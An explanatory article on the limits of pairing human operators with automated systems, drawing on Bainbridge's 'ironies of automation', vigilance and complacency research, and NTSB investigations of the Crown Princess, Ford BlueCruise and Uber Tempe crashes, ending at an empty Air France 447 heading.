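# The limits of combining human operators with automated systems in high-risk work, as accidents show them

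## Background: operators, automated systems and accident investigations

Software controls airliners, ships, pipelines, hospital pumps and a growing number of cars much of the time, with a person on hand to watch it, correct it or take over. That person is called the operator, and may be a pilot, a driver, a watch officer, a clinician or someone assisting a vehicle from a remote office. The combination usually works. When it fails badly, governments often investigate, and their reports are the source of much of what is known about how far operators and automated systems can make up for each other's faults.

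### Supervisory control

In what engineers call supervisory control, software acts directly on a process while an operator sets goals, watches and intervenes. A simple example is a ship on autopilot, where the process is the ship's movement through the water. Sensors measure heading and position, and software compares them with the course the watch officer has set and moves the rudder to correct any difference. This loop runs continuously without a person in it. The officer is part of a slower loop around it, in which they read the heading, position and alarms on a bridge display, look out of the window, and occasionally give the software a new course or override it by taking the wheel.

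The officer can fail at four points in the slower loop:

- The officer may not see the problem, because the display does not show it or shows it in a corner where nobody is looking.
- The officer may see that the ship is swinging about and not understand why.
- An officer who does understand may still decide badly, for instance by waiting for the swings to settle when there is no sea room left.
- The decision may be right and the action fail, because the officer is out of practice at steering by hand, because time runs out, or because the software cancels the command.

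Automatic control can also hide a problem from the operator. An autopilot that corrects for a growing disturbance keeps the ship on course, so the officer sees nothing wrong until the rudder reaches its limit. If the display and the software use the same sensors, one faulty sensor gives both wrong readings.

### Levels of automation

How much the operator does varies widely from system to system. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale that researchers still use. At level 1 the person does everything. Over the next few levels the computer offers options, then a shortlist, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. This step is important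 because an operator who does nothing no longer prevents the action. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in what it reports afterwards. At level 10 the operator has no part.

A single number for a system's level of automation is a crude description. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let each stage have its own level. They also insisted that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace part of it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study real control rooms, agreed with Kaber that even such refined models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are useful for specifying who is supposed to do what, but are a poor guide to what a tired operator will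 do on a night shift.

SAE, the engineering body whose terms the car industry uses, defines six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021): no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at every moment.

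NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from the US road safety regulator, gives drivers the same instruction at Levels 0, 1 and 2: "You drive, you monitor." The system first drives at Level 3, with the person available to take over on request. A driver whose car steers itself round a motorway bend at Level 2 therefore has the same duties as one whose car only sounds warnings, although the driver's hands and feet have much less to do. The chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, likewise counts the person in the seat as driving even with both feet off the pedals. Under a formal vocabulary entry, *level 2 driving automation*, the system controls the car's motion and the driver "completes the object and event detection and response". A Level 2 car that steers towards a stopped lorry may therefore still be within its definition, because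 spotting the lorry was part of the driver's job.

SAE also defines the driver's role by what the design expects, not by what the driver does, so a driver who ignores the road still counts as the driver. This definition is sensible for a standard, but it means that a system's level is no evidence that people can perform the role expected at that level. Advertisements, however, more commonly present Level 2 as a convenience that reduces stress and relieves the monotony of driving, according to SAE's own magazine, SAE Update (2022).

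### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic argument that this division of labour contains a trap is in Lisanne Bainbridge's five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She defined an irony as a set of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what was expected.

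Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks of people as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, which get built into the plant along with the automation. Bainbridge had no figures for these errors, and reported that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because the numbers were hard to interpret. More important for the rest of her argument, designers can automate only what they know how to automate. Operators are left with the other tasks, whether or not people are good at them.

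In practice, the operator's job is to watch the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced process operator changes the plant's output with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and sends the output swinging around the target. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who spend long enough only watching become inexperienced again. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often and do not retain classroom teaching without practice. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

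An operator who takes over also needs time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who must step in at once does not have that time. If an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

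Bainbridge thought it "humanly impossible" for operators to keep watch over an automated system in which little happens. Citing laboratory work published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

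Her last premise rests more on logic than on psychology. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and weigh more variables, so the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet the plant's owners may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for that decision. Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already controlling the plant.

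The point about checking is strongest where the operator has only the computer's output to rely on. A driver can see a lorry through the windscreen without redoing the car's calculations, so for drivers the argument depends mainly on the premises about attention and practice, which experiments and accidents can test. Bainbridge also recognised that automation can improve performance. She cited experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand when they controlled a single loop, but better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

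She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator, though they cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

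Barry Strauch's 2018 article, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, borrows Bainbridge's title and compares her argument with the accidents that followed it. Strauch had worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, and had taken part in several of the investigations he describes. One concerned the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. The captain and staff captain switched on an integrated navigation system, which steers the ship along a planned route, and entered a sea state that did not match the actual conditions. The ship began to wander. Alarms showed that it had reached its turn limit, and the two men raised the steering limit to silence them, which allowed the rudder to swing further. About 17 minutes after switching the system on, they gave the watch to the second mate and left the bridge.

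As the turns grew, the second mate, who did not know about the settings, disconnected the automation and steered by hand, as operators learn to do when automation behaves strangely. Each of his corrections made the next swing larger, until the ship heeled to 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people on board, 298 were injured. In terms of the loop described above, he saw the problem and acted quickly, but he failed to understand it and then failed to steer correctly. Bainbridge wrote 23 years before the 2006 accident that an operator who takes over might set the process oscillating and be unable to tell whether the system or his own correction was at fault.

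The match is close, but Strauch chose these accidents to illustrate Bainbridge's argument, so they show that the problem is real and are little guide to how often it occurs. He also acknowledged that flying had become safer. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. By the time of his article they were rare, which he attributed partly to more reliable equipment and better training. By "unresolved" he meant only that no developer can yet promise a faultless system, so regulators and the public will still want an operator present, and an operator who is there mainly for emergencies is in the position Bainbridge described. Nor had every airline adopted her simplest remedy, manual practice. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 discouraged its pilots from flying manually even occasionally.

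More recently, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argued in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the standard remedies of training, procedures and better design can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

### What an accident investigation establishes

Governments typically investigate commercial aircraft accidents themselves, under international rules. In the United States, Congress has charged the NTSB, an independent federal agency, with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, as well as significant events on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines and in commercial space flight. The board therefore investigates light aircraft accidents routinely but does not investigate most car crashes, and its mandate does not cover hospital equipment or weapons. This makes its record uneven across different kinds of high-risk work.

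Investigators travel to the site, collect flight logs and maintenance records, and interview people. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes a party system, in which the board can bring in other organisations and companies as parties to the investigation. If the event turns out to be a crime, the local police or the FBI take the lead.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the board establishes the facts, conditions and circumstances of an accident, uses them to determine "one or more probable causes", and issues safety recommendations. A probable cause is the board's judgement, based on the evidence, of what brought the accident about. (In American criminal law, the same term means the ground for an arrest or a search.) A contributing factor is something that helped the accident to happen, or made it worse, but that the board does not consider the main cause. No measurement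 separates the two, and other careful investigators might draw the line elsewhere. The *Crown Princess* report, as quoted by Strauch, listed three contributing factors: the two captains' inappropriate inputs, their failure to steady the ship's heading before they left the bridge, and the crew's inadequate training in the navigation system.

A court, by contrast, decides who is liable or guilty. The board's investigations have no opposing sides, and under the regulation reprinted in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* (2025), they are not conducted to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. In the U.S. Code, Congress has also barred the use of any part of a board report on an accident as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. The regulations apply this bar to the report that contains the board's determinations, including probable cause. *Definitions* (2010),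 in the Code of Federal Regulations, separately defines a "factual accident report", which contains the results of the investigator's work.

Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a suit between Olympic Air and a helicopter company in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible. The court still struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. A probable cause that names the pilot is therefore not a legal finding against the pilot, and the board and a court can reach different conclusions about the same crash without either being mistaken.

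### People, design and organisation

The *Crown Princess* findings that Strauch quotes concern the captains' actions and the training of the company's crews. Strauch also points to the design of the navigation system, which had more functions than the captains could reasonably use, or could master in the training they received. These explanations can all be true at once, which is the usual difficulty with such accidents. The second mate could not diagnose a fault while steering a heeling ship, and perhaps nobody could have. But he was in that position because of settings he did not know about, on a system that his colleagues did not understand.

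Some limits come from people, and a keener or more talented operator would run into them too. Others come from the design, including what the display shows, how many modes the system has and which tasks the designers left to the operator. The organisation sets further limits through training, staffing and rules about when operators may use manual control. Researchers in system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of the whole system, would warn against separating these sources too sharply. The distinction still matters because the remedy depends on it. Retraining an operator does nothing about a limit that every operator shares, and a new display does little for a crew whose employer never lets them practise. For each way operators and automation fail together, the question is therefore how much of the limit comes from the person, the design and the organisation.

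## Monitoring a system that seldom fails

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display from Norman Mackworth, a Cambridge psychologist who worked on radar watchkeeping during the Second World War. The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long an airborne operator could usefully search a screen for submarines. In the clock test in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step a second, and had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps. The double jumps came at irregular intervals, 12 in each half-hour of a two-hour session. Watchers missed about 16 per cent of them in the first half-hour, about 26 per cent in the second and about 28 per cent in the last.

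This decline in the detection of rare signals over time on watch is called the vigilance decrement. The people in the clock test were trying, had nothing else to do, and could see the pointer clearly. Rest breaks every half-hour largely prevented the decline, as did telling people whether they had caught each signal. The effect is moderate, since even at their worst Mackworth's watchers caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps. But they had a signal every two and a half minutes on average, while a driver whose car steers itself may go for years without meeting a stationary car in a fast lane.

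People are more likely to miss a hazard when hazards are rare, however long they have been watching. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) discusses two laboratory studies of this. When half of the road scenes contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second of footage to judge 80 per cent of the scenes correctly, and older viewers needed a little under half a second. When only 1 per cent of scenes contained a hazard, people given a brief view missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time.

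### Complacency and distraction

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes require. The best-known experiment on it is in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. People without pilot training kept a marker on target, managed fuel and watched engine gauges in a simplified flight simulation. An automated system monitored the gauges and corrected most faults, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5 or about 56 per cent, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for the others.

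Participants with the variable system caught 82 per cent of the automation's failures, while those with the constant system caught 33 per cent. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the failures efficiently with either system. The poor performers in the first experiment could therefore evidently do the task, but they had other work, the automation behaved predictably, and they gave it less attention than it needed.

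Nobody could die in the simulation, which may have made people more careless than they would be on a road. But the simulated system missed one fault in eight, which makes it far less reliable than anything a car company would sell. People presumably check a more reliable system even less, though the experiment doesn't measure how much less.

Distraction is attention drawn away from the task by something else, such as a phone, a map or a conversation. It also causes fatal crashes in cars without automation. A crash can involve both complacency and distraction, because a driver who checks the automation too little may be doing something else instead. The vigilance decrement, complacency and distraction need different remedies. Shorter monitoring shifts help against the vigilance decrement but do little about a driver who has decided that the car can manage. Locking the phone removes one distraction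 but doesn't prevent daydreaming.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using it in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, killing three people.

On 24 February, on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the NTSB calculated that the Honda had been in clear view for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Shortly before, a woman driving a car without cruise control had changed lanes to avoid the same Honda. The Ford driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He told police, "I saw a black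 thing, and that's about all," and they saw no sign that he was drunk.

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 with a 45 mph limit. The Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph. It struck a Hyundai whose driver had apparently stopped to help a broken-down Toyota Prius. The Hyundai and Prius drivers both died; one had been standing in the road and the other getting out of his car. The NTSB estimated the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08, and thought she was probably using her phone. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. According to Newsday, the case had no trial date when the NTSB published its findings.

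Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered. Three functions might have reacted. The first was adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Both cars were traveling above 65 mph, and Ford designed the function not to slow at those speeds for stationary vehicles, meaning those that the sensors have never registered as moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking in fast traffic.

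Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it required the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, from the camera and radar combined. In Philadelphia the sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, at confidence 0. The collision warning, which has a lower threshold, came in the last 0.2 seconds, if the driver received it at all. In San Antonio the module that stores these readings recorded nothing, perhaps because the crash cut its power. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary car at highway speed and at night.

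The driver was therefore the only real safeguard against this hazard. The owner's manual warned that cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but did not mention that above 65 mph it would ignore stationary vehicles. This is an example of Bainbridge's leftover task in a consumer product. Ford's engineers could not make the car reliably tell a stopped vehicle from a bridge at that range, so they left that task to drivers, who had little reason to expect it.

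The vigilance decrement fits these crashes worst of the three explanations. The San Antonio car had been running for 26 minutes and the Philadelphia car for 16, and neither driver seems to have been keeping watch with gradually declining attention. The NTSB attributed both crashes to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, with alcohol as a further cause in Philadelphia. The evidence for overreliance is fairly direct in San Antonio, because the owner had bought the car new, it had covered nearly 12,000 miles, and he understood the system. In Philadelphia, investigators could not interview the driver or establish how well she knew BlueCruise, and she was drunk enough that she might have looked at her phone even in a car without it.

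### How the monitoring system passed both drivers as attentive

Ford did not simply trust drivers to watch the road. A camera on top of the steering column follows the driver's eyes and head while BlueCruise is on, and works as follows:

1. When the driver looks away from the road, a timer starts.
2. After 5 seconds of continuous looking away, the car gives a visual alert with a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the visual alert comes alone and the chime follows 3 seconds later.
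3. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent, and finally the car brakes, to about 6 mph or to a stop.
4. If the camera detects a look at the road lasting even 0.2 seconds, the timer goes back to zero.

At 74.7 mph a car travels about 167 metres in the 5 seconds before the first alert. In Philadelphia the bend and slope of the road gave the driver an unobstructed view of at least 524 feet (160 metres), or about 5 seconds at her speed. A driver there could have looked away for the whole visible approach and crashed at about the moment of the first alert.

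The reset is the larger flaw because it lets a driver look away for just under 5 seconds, glance up for a fifth of a second and look away again, indefinitely, without getting an alert. Such a driver watches the road about 4 per cent of the time.

The San Antonio driver's last 5 seconds were a milder version of this. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the timer. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. However, the one picture it took, 2 seconds before impact, seems to show his left eye closed and his right eye partly open.

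Each of the San Antonio driver's looks at the screen was within the 2 seconds that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens allow for a single glance. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that NTSB cites, drivers steering for themselves met a sudden hazard just after looking back at the road. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average and collided more often. The San Antonio driver's looks at the road were shorter than either response time, so he had little chance of recognising a stopped car and acting before he looked down again.

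The system failed differently in Philadelphia, where it recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds before impact, with high confidence that she was attentive. The picture from 2 seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding the edge of a dark rectangular object above the steering wheel. In November 2024 investigators sat a man of similar height in the same position in a stationary Mach-E and had him hold a phone where the object had been. Whenever he looked at the phone, upright or sideways, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera points at the driver's face from below, so it cannot show what is between the driver and the road. It measures gaze direction, which Ford's software treated as attention to the road.

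### The Uber crash in Tempe

Both Ford drivers were private motorists, and one was drunk. Fatal crashes can also happen with a trained operator who is paid to watch. Uber had one in a Volvo test car that its experimental software was driving in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph. That should have been early enough to avoid hitting her, but Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle and unknown object, and finally settled mostly on bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions and predicted her path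 afresh. So although she was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object, often a stationary one, outside the car's path.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that the pedestrian was directly in the car's path. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms were common and the company wanted to avoid braking hard unnecessarily. During that second the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alarm sounded when the second began. The alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

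A camera facing the operator showed that she spent about a third of the trip looking down towards the centre console, where, investigators concluded, her phone was streaming a television programme. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact, roughly when the sensors first detected Herzberg, and looked up about a second before the car hit. She turned the wheel in the last few hundredths of a second and braked after the collision.

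The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its lack of adequate means of dealing with their complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had previously put two people in each car but had cut this to one some months earlier, and managers seldom looked at the camera recordings. The operator was paid to observe and had no journey of her own to make, yet she behaved much as the San Antonio driver did six years later, which makes it harder to blame the problem on careless customers. However, this is only one operator, and many others drove the same cars without killing anyone.

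### Is it rational to check a reliable system rarely?

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, thought researchers were too quick to call operators complacent. In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), and in earlier work with Toshiyuki Inagaki, he argued that missing a failure does not by itself show complacency. An operator with several things to watch can look at each only some of the time, so even the best schedule will miss some events. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would look and show that the real one looked less often. Moray called operators who look as often as the ideal one "eutactic". He called those who look more often sceptics, and their extra checking wastes effort.

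A simple model shows what such a standard involves. Suppose a system fails λ times an hour on average, each check takes *c* of the operator's time and effort, and an unnoticed failure does damage at a rate of *L* an hour. An operator who checks every *T* hours spends *c*/*T* an hour on checking. Each failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so the expected damage is λ*LT*/2 an hour. The sum of checking effort and expected damage is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*L*). If engineers make the system a hundred times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer, so in this model a sensible operator should check less often as the system improves.

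This is a fair objection to the 1993 experiment, which measured how many failures people caught but didn't compare their checking with an optimum. The gap between 33 and 82 per cent does show that people whose system had constant reliability could have caught more failures. Whether they should have tried depends on the value of their other two tasks, which the experimenters didn't calculate.

The objection is weaker for driving. In the model, damage builds up gradually, as it might in a chemical process that drifts out of range. But a stationary car does no damage until the driver has run out of room to stop or steer, and then it does all of it at once. The longest safe interval between checks therefore depends on how far ahead the driver can see, and it does not grow when the system improves. The length of each check matters as well as the frequency. The San Antonio driver looked at the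 road three times in 5 seconds, which would satisfy most schedules, but no look was long enough for him to take anything in.

An ideal operator would also have to know the failure rate, and experience is a poor guide to it when failures are rare. Someone who has driven 12,000 miles without a failure can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is no higher than about one in 4,000 miles. The failures also do not occur at random. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control would fail to respond to a stationary car every time, and a driver who had never encountered one could not have learned this from experience.

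The optimal rate of checking also depends on whose risk is counted. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries, and the three people who died were all outside the Fords. A driver who weighs only the personal risk against the convenience of looking at a map might reach Moray's optimum and still check far less than other road users would want. Moray's argument is probably right as a criticism of how psychologists used the word "complacency". It also explains why telling drivers to try harder has so little effect, since infrequent checking seems to benefit them on nearly every trip.

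### Would better driver monitoring solve the problem?

Much stricter monitoring is possible. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, already requires it for a top rating. The table compares its requirements, as the NTSB describes them, with the system in the two Fords.

| Driver's behaviour | Ford's system in the 2022 cars | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
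| Repeated short looks away | No limit on the total | Detect 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road needed to reset the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detect |

In the last 30 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds, well over the European limit of 10, and none of his recorded glances at the road would have reset the timer under the European rule. A system that met the phone requirement might well have caught the Philadelphia driver too. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require all new Level 2 cars to have monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and times its alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away. It also recommended that Ford make the same changes in its new vehicles.

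These changes seem worth making, but the San Antonio crash gives a reason to doubt how well they would work. The driver got one alert 29 seconds before the crash and another at 8 seconds, when the Honda was about 267 metres ahead and already in view. The second alert worked as Ford had designed it to, returning his eyes to the road for at least a moment, but within 3 seconds he was looking mostly at the screen again. A stricter system would have given him more alerts, and requiring a longer look at the road might have been enough, but nobody can know whether he would have responded differently.

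A more basic difficulty is that drivers can look at an obstacle and still fail to avoid it. In the test-track study *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. A vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, to which the automation did not react. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, but 21 of 76 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. They apparently expected the car to deal with it. A camera that measures gaze would not have detected the problem. Ford's camera also cannot detect drunkenness or drowsiness, so it would not flag a drunk driver who looks straight ahead.

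Drivers' behaviour also changes with the system. NTSB cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a body funded by American insurers, in which drivers using a hands-on Level 2 system got a warning to put their hands back on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. In another study, drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a later version of a manufacturer's system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with an earlier one. In an IIHS survey, owners of cars with Level 2 systems from three manufacturers thought it safer to do other things while the system was on than while driving by hand. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh would have predicted this pattern, although the survey did not measure how the owners actually drive.

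There is only weak evidence that supervised automation makes driving safer overall, a benefit that might make some inattention acceptable. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes. But when Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, she found no lower crash rate for the Level 2 cars, and concluded that such systems are mainly a convenience. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise existed. She also compared cars by their equipment, so if owners used the system for only a small part of their driving, a benefit or a harm could disappear in the average. The finding therefore doesn't show that Level 2 is dangerous, but it leaves manufacturers without a demonstrated safety gain to weigh against the inattention.

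Ford told The Wall Street Journal for *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* that drivers had covered more than half a billion miles with its system, and that the system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. The mileage means little without a crash rate for similar drivers on the same kinds of road. The larger problem is the condition that drivers pay attention, because relying on the system tends to erode their attention. Confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019, which the newspaper reviewed, describe drivers who stopped paying attention to the road or did not respond to warnings to retake control. Ford replied that it improved the displays and messages before the launch.

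The NTSB considers monitoring only one approach and prefers automation designed to keep drivers involved. It cites work on cars that let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. Drivers stay more engaged when the car follows the lane a little less exactly and they share the steering, but only if their hands are on the wheel. Such a design may be hard to sell, because it makes the automation slightly worse so that the driver and the car perform better together.

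Other remedies don't depend on the driver's attention. The board wants Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers could turn it off, and to stop drivers from setting the speed-limiting cruise control as much as 20 mph over the limit. A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at up to about 90 mph, including in darkness. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph, the San Antonio speed, would hit an obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking hard 146 feet away. According to a study of American crash data, the lower speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76 per cent to under 1 per cent.

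### The response since March 2026

The board's recommendations are not binding. On the day the board announced its findings, Ford pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Ford also noted that alcohol had impaired one of the two drivers, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Both points are accurate. The cruise control worked as Ford had designed it, so the board criticized the design.

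NHTSA had been investigating BlueCruise since the 2024 crashes and had received more than 2,000 reports of problems from drivers. About three dozen of the reports involved crashes, nine with the hands-free mode engaged. Jacobs writes in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford told the agency its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse.

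American regulators were moving slowly on monitoring standards before the report came out. In 2020 the board had asked NHTSA and SAE to develop standards together, but SAE showed little interest. NHTSA told the investigators in July 2025 that it could do the work alone, and it presented some early research results that November. The board replaced its old request with the new one, which it listed as awaiting a response. The European Union already required new models to have systems that track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, and the rule was due to extend to all new vehicles in July 2026.

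Both of the board's recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so accepting them would not require the company to change vehicles already on the road. According to The Wall Street Journal, more than two million Ford cars and trucks had BlueCruise or some of its elements in 2025.

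## Taking back control at short notice

A takeover is the transfer of control from the automation to the operator. Neither Ford driver took over before the crash, and the operator in Tempe did so only as the car reached Elaine Herzberg. A takeover can happen because the software requests it, a fault forces it, or the operator chooses it. The second mate of the *Crown Princess* chose to take over and did so promptly, but with bad results.

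To take back control, an operator needs enough time, situation awareness and practised skill. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. An operator can have any two of time, awareness and skill but lack the third, though people tend to lump them together as "reaction time". A driver whose car hands back control a minute before a motorway exit has plenty of time but may not know where the lorries are. A pilot may know that the aircraft is stalling but never have practised the recovery. Extra time often improves awareness, because the operator can use it to look around, but it doesn't improve skill.

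### The time budget

The time requirement can be written as a budget:

time available ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act

The last term includes the time the vehicle itself takes to slow down or turn.

Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h alerts its driver to take over 7 seconds before it would reach a stationary lorry. It covers 33.3 metres a second, so the driver has about 233 metres. Say the driver needs 1 second to notice the alert, 2 to look up and understand the scene, 1 to decide to brake and half a second to reach the pedal. That uses 150 metres and leaves 83. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 69 metres, with 14 to spare. If understanding the scene takes 3 seconds instead of 2, only 50 metres are left and the car hits the lorry at about 63 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared,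 even the quicker driver hits it at about 60 km/h. The durations are invented, but a small delay can make this much difference because the car keeps moving at full speed until the driver brakes.

Researchers have timed many takeovers, mostly in driving simulators. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. Drivers were slower with a phone or tablet in their hands, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds.

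These experiments usually measure the time to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or a pedal, so an average of 2.7 seconds doesn't show that a 7-second warning is long enough. By then the driver has noticed the request and begun to act, but may have barely started to understand the situation and choose a response, because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave simulator drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' notice. Those with 5 seconds decided sooner, and generally decided worse. The faster responses in urgent situations may therefore mean only that pressure makes people move earlier.

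These experiments probably also overstate how well drivers take back control on the road, because the car issues a clear request and participants usually know they are in a study of automated driving. Neither the Ford drivers nor the Uber operator got a request to take over in time to use it. Drivers also differ in what they were doing before the request. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed findings on Level 2 systems. Some studies found that drivers' mental workload was poorly matched to the task, while others found it much the same as in manual driving. An average takeover time is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular driver knew about the situation when the request came.

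### Air France 447

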